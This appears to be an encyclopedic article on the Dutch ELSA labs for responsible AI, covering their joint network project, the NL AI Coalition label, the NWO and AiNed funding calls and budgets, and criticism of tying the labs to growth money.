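Plantinga leads the labs' joint network project, "Generating impact with ELSA labs", with Astrid Boeijen and Maurice Groten of the Brightlands AI Hub, an alliance of companies, researchers and public bodies in Limburg. The leaders of the other four labs are members of the project. According to the Netherlands AI Coalition, the blueprint should contain principles for cooperation, methods, impact and sustainability, and a learning network should spread the labs' findings. The project should end in late 2028.

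The main event so far was a conference in Wageningen on 13 June 2024. The workshops brought together 28 researchers from six labs: the five funded under the call and a lab on poverty and debt in Heerlen, which the interior ministry funded directly. The researchers concluded that the labs tended to concentrate on privacy or transparency in a single application and to neglect larger problems, such as the market power of technology companies and the loss of skills at work. They also complained that they often lacked the technical details needed for a proper analysis, and warned that unequal power between partners can lead to "ethics washing". They advised labs to build trust with partners but remain distanced and critical, which is hard to do when a partner controls access to the system.

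The Heerlen lab also concluded that raising ethical questions too early can hinder innovation, whereas ELSA researchers have usually worried about raising them too late.

The conference produced five shared principles: tackle major social problems, involve all four kinds of partner, work in repeated rounds, anticipate effects beyond the single application, and combine disciplines. The Netherlands AI Coalition presents the last two as new additions to its seven requirements. But ELSA researchers in genomics already knew them, so the labs spent part of their first two years rediscovering them. Perhaps the 2021 requirements should have included both.

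The organisers also concluded that no single approach suits every lab. This limits what a blueprint can offer, since a new lab cannot work out from general principles whom to invite or what to do when the police and activists refuse to meet. The five principles are a start on a blueprint, and Wageningen University & Research's *Generating impact with ELSA labs* lists the project as active, but no finished version seems to have appeared yet.

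Apart from the conference, the project's most visible products are magazines. *ELSA Labs Magazine 3* (Plantinga, Aarts and colleagues, 2025) includes the labs' partners' accounts of their own experience and an interview with a citizen representative. This makes the third edition less dependent on the researchers' view of themselves, although the people who run the programme still produce it. Plantinga has also named the labs as one reason for the Netherlands' first place in the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index ranks countries, so this result is little evidence of whether any of the five labs has done its work well.

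## How the call was tied to the Netherlands AI Coalition and AiNed

The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) gave ELSA labs a label, NWO gave them grants, and AiNed later paid for more labs. The coalition launched the 2021 call together with NWO, and AiNed began as one of the coalition's own plans, according to NL AIC. The call and AiNed had separate budgets. NWO awarded €10.9 million to the first five labs. The Growth Fund set aside around €10 million for ELSA labs within AiNed, as NL AIC reported in the position paper, and this money went to a later call.

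AiNed was already under way when the first call opened. According to the Dutch enterprise agency RVO (2025), the economic affairs ministry submitted the AiNed proposal to the Growth Fund in September 2020, and the fund's advisory committee received it in January 2021. The first call nevertheless drew on other funding, including the Dutch Research Agenda and "kick-start funds" from the ministry, according to NL AIC.

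The coalition did not say how much start-up money there was. The agenda's share of the call's €11.73 million budget was capped at €7.5 million, so at least €4.2 million came from elsewhere. The start-up money covered all of that if it was the only other source, but it may have been much less if the other four ministries also contributed.

### What the label was for

Kees van der Klauw, the coalition's manager, wanted Dutch AI projects to fit together and learn from each other, and intended the label to show which ones did. The label was open to public-private partnerships lasting several years. These partnerships had to spread knowledge about AI, solve problems that many organisations share, speed up responsible innovation, and bring the relevant parties together. An ELSA lab also had to meet the coalition's criteria for ELSA research.

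NL AIC probably announced the first six labelled labs in July or August 2021, before initiatives were due. The announcement is undated, but it describes the NWO call as recently launched and recommends the position paper of July 2021.

| Labelled lab | Aim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty and Debt | Use AI to prevent or reduce problem debts | Probably the Heerlen lab, which the interior ministry funded directly |
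| Healthy Society & AI | Promote healthy living, especially among vulnerable people, and improve care for heart and metabolic disease | No known NWO grant, though ELSA-NN works on similar problems |
| Learning with AI | Study how people learn with AI and test educational products | No known NWO grant |
| Public Policy | Help government make fairer and more effective policy choices | No known NWO grant |
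| Urban Digital Twins | Try out plans for public space on a digital model | No known NWO grant |
| AI, Media & Democracy | Study and develop AI for the media sector | NWO grant in January 2022 |

The coalition called this "the founding of the first six ELSA Labs", but in the same announcement it wished them success in setting up their consortia and finding money. At that point a labelled lab could be little more than a plan. At least one winner of the NWO call already had a name and a programme, so the call did not create the first labs. It funded five of them for five or six years of research.

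NL AIC also gave the label to another winner, AI-MAPS, in a later group of three, and in *The Defence ELSA Lab* (2022) it congratulated the defence lab on both its label and its grant. At least three of the five winners therefore had the label at some point, but only the media lab is known to have had it before NWO decided.

A later case shows that the connection was loose. A medical lab called Value Alignment in Medical AI (VAMAI) received the label in November 2023, according to EWUU (2023), an alliance of Utrecht's medical centre and universities in Eindhoven, Wageningen and Utrecht. The lab did not announce an NWO grant until January 2026. EWUU (2026) credits its own seed funding with laying the foundation for the successful proposal and does not mention the label. The label may have helped labs find partners, but there is no evidence that it helped them win grants.

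### AiNed's call for companies

In January 2023 NWO announced the call "NGF AiNed - ELSA Labs" (NGF stands for National Growth Fund). NWO described it as the second of three calls on human-centred AI, following the 2021 call. According to Holland High Tech, it had a budget of about €8 million, which was expected to fund four projects.

In the first call, the labs' questions came from public bodies. The new source of money changed this, and the second call required at least half of the labs to work on ELSA questions from companies developing AI for the market. The other labs could still work on questions from other parties.

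NWO also changed the subjects. Computable lists health and care; mobility, transport and logistics; technical industry; and energy and sustainability. Every project had to have a clear economic impact. Defence, public safety and the media, which each had a category in 2021, were no longer on the list. Of the first five labs, only the health lab in Groningen would clearly have fitted one of the listed subjects.

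NWO had expected to open the call by the end of March 2023, but it came much later. The deadline for initiatives was 7 May 2024, and by then the budget was €6.8 million. *NGF AiNed ELSA Labs*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's logic institute (ILLC), gives 1 October 2024 as the final deadline. Applicants had almost five months between the two deadlines, compared with nine weeks in 2021, which is an improvement for consortia that want to design a project with citizens or small companies.

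All applicants had to address the broad question of what specific cases can teach us about other uses of AI. The first five labs had been left to answer it largely through their joint network project, after they started.

### The labs and their budgets

NWO announced four awards on 28 March 2025. Three of the labs are:

- **Clinical decision support**, led by Johan Kwisthout at Radboud University, which studies when doctors can responsibly use AI advice in choosing treatments with their patients.
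- **AI for Health Equity**, led by Anniek de Ruijter and Julia van Weert at the University of Amsterdam, which studies how medical AI can avoid widening inequalities in care.
- **Technical Industry**, led by Ming Cao at the University of Groningen, which studies what keeps manufacturers from adopting AI.

The three universities' announcements do not name the fourth lab. The University of Twente later called its own project the first ELSA lab in energy, so the fourth lab was not about energy. Mobility is a reasonable guess, because none of the other known labs covers it.

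At first sight, the reported budgets do not fit the €6.8 million total. Radboud University's *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare* gives €1.7 million for Kwisthout's lab and €2.3 million for the Amsterdam lab. University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025) gives a total budget of €2.4 million for the Groningen-led lab. These three budgets add up to €6.4 million, which would leave only €0.4 million for the fourth lab.

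Some universities probably reported the whole project budget, including what partners pay, and others only the grant. The clearest evidence comes from the energy lab, AI4ES, which won its grant later under the same call. University of Twente's *AI4ES project awarded National Growth Fund Grant to advance responsible AI* splits the lab's €3.7 million budget into €1.7 million from NWO and €2 million from co-funders. Kwisthout's grant was also €1.7 million, and four grants of that size come to €6.8 million.

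If so, partners pay about €0.6 million in Amsterdam and €0.7 million in Groningen. But the University of Amsterdam attributes the full €2.3 million to NWO, and Groningen later did the same with its €2.4 million. Both universities may have been careless in distinguishing NWO's money from the partners', because otherwise a fourth lab would have almost no money.

A grant of €1.7 million is about a fifth smaller than the average in the first call. In the energy lab, co-funders contribute more than half of the total budget. Their contribution may be staff time or equipment rather than cash, but the lab could hardly operate without it, which makes it harder for researchers to give them unwelcome advice.

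### What happened to the third call

There is no sign that NWO held the third competition. Instead, it seems to have funded two more labs under the second call. Granted AI, a website that copies information from funders' pages, lists one headline about four research projects and another about "two additional research projects", both under the AiNed ELSA call. One of the additional projects is AI4ES, which runs from September 2026 to August 2030. The other is almost certainly VAMAI, which has a total budget of €2.3 million, although EWUU does not mention AiNed by name.

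The budget also fits this explanation. Zorg voor innoveren's *AiNed ELSA Labs call 3*, an entry in a Dutch guide to funding for healthcare innovation, lists a budget of €10.2 million but no deadline. Six grants of €1.7 million total exactly that. The €10.2 million was therefore probably AiNed's entire budget for ELSA labs, which the position paper put at "around 10 million", and NWO has now spent it.

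Adding labs to an existing call spares researchers another round of applications, which was a source of frustration in the Dutch Research Agenda. It also excludes anyone who was waiting for the third call, including groups that had no consortium ready in 2024.

The €10.2 million for ELSA labs is only about 5 per cent of AiNed's total award, which the fund's advisory committee, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, puts at €189 million for 2021 to 2030. The Dutch genomics programme spent the same share on ELSA two decades ago.

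### Twelve labs instead of thirty

The coalition wanted thirty ELSA labs by 2027. By late 2026, twelve labs had known funding: five from the first call, six from AiNed, and the poverty and debt lab in Heerlen. The University of Amsterdam also mentions an ELSA lab on AI for people with low literacy, which would make thirteen unless it is the unnamed fourth lab. Cities or companies may have paid for others. Even so, the coalition is unlikely to reach its target in time.

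AiNed is also unlikely to get more money from the Growth Fund. The Dutch government decided to phase out the fund and cancel its fourth and fifth rounds, but to honour earlier awards, including AiNed's. The national quantum technology programme had counted on the fourth round for an extra €60 million and had to revise its plans.

The coalition now operates as AI Coalition 4 NL (AIC4NL). According to Computable, it has hundreds of participants and combines national working groups with seven regional AI hubs. It wants Dutch companies to make much more use of responsible AI, and it wants new Dutch AI companies with international ambitions. Its foundation also coordinates AiNed, the programme that funds the ELSA calls. NWO still runs those calls, but the coalition is now closer to the funding than it was in 2021, when it could say that it had no part in allocating the grants.

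### For and against growth money

In the University of Groningen's *Our challenge is to de-risk the use of AI in Dutch industry* (2025), Cao and Christos Emmanouilidis, a co-applicant from Groningen's Faculty of Economics and Business, argue for growth funding. Dutch manufacturers, especially small ones, have been slow to adopt AI, partly because they are uncertain about the rules. A company may want to use a language model without disclosing confidential information. A warehouse robot needs cameras to find its way, but the cameras also film the workers. If researchers can establish what is acceptable, companies can adopt AI while workers keep their privacy. The lab groups companies with the same question into "use case families", so that one answer can help a whole sector. Its doctoral researcher is based in the law faculty.

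AiNed's sponsors make a similar argument. They expect ELSA labs to increase citizens' trust in AI and give organisations legal certainty, which should also benefit start-ups and applied research. Dutch companies could also prepare early for European AI rules and help shape them. Kwisthout adds that rules are pointless if they are technically impossible to follow. He compares medical AI to an MRI scanner, which an oncologist can use safely without knowing exactly how it works because of the manufacturer's quality control and the oncologist's training.

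This argument is good when a product is worth having and only the rules are unclear, but less helpful when the product itself is in doubt. Groningen describes the "societal issue" behind its lab as the slow adoption of AI in manufacturing "because of the complex ELSA considerations". This description treats ethical and legal concerns as the obstacle and faster adoption as the goal. That is close to the use of ELSA as an add-on that the Norwegian researchers had criticised. The coalition's position paper repeated their criticism in 2021 while welcoming the Growth Fund's money.

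The fund's advisory committee is pushing further in the same direction, complaining that projects do not always keep the route to market in mind. It wants each step to contribute to a new product or company. A lab that advises a company to abandon a product has little to show by that standard, even if the advice is good. The committee also accepts a second route, in which government builds the results into policy, and this would suit many ELSA labs better.

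The ZZD-coalitie, a Dutch civil society coalition that campaigns for careful and caring digitalisation, raised a broader objection in late 2026. It argued that a narrow set of interests, including the AI Deltaplan, a plan for Dutch AI, had shaped the government's vision for AI. It also objected that the government assumes AI should expand without asking whether this growth serves the public or justifies the social and environmental harm. The coalition had earlier called for councils in which citizens take part in decisions about AI.

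The ZZD-coalitie was not writing about ELSA labs, and some AiNed labs do take up such questions. The energy lab plans to study the carbon footprint of data centres as well as opportunities for companies, according to 4TU.Ethics' *ELSA AI Lab for Energy and Sustainability*. The Health Equity lab has far more public and civil society partners than companies, and VAMAI worked with the Dutch Patients' Federation on its plans. Labs can evidently work on public values while receiving growth money.

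The pressure may increase, however. The Growth Fund's annual report for 2025 states that AiNed's instruments need to focus more on building a national AI industry, and cites the same AI Deltaplan that the ZZD-coalitie objects to. The six AiNed labs already have their grants, so a change in focus would affect them less than it would affect any later labs.
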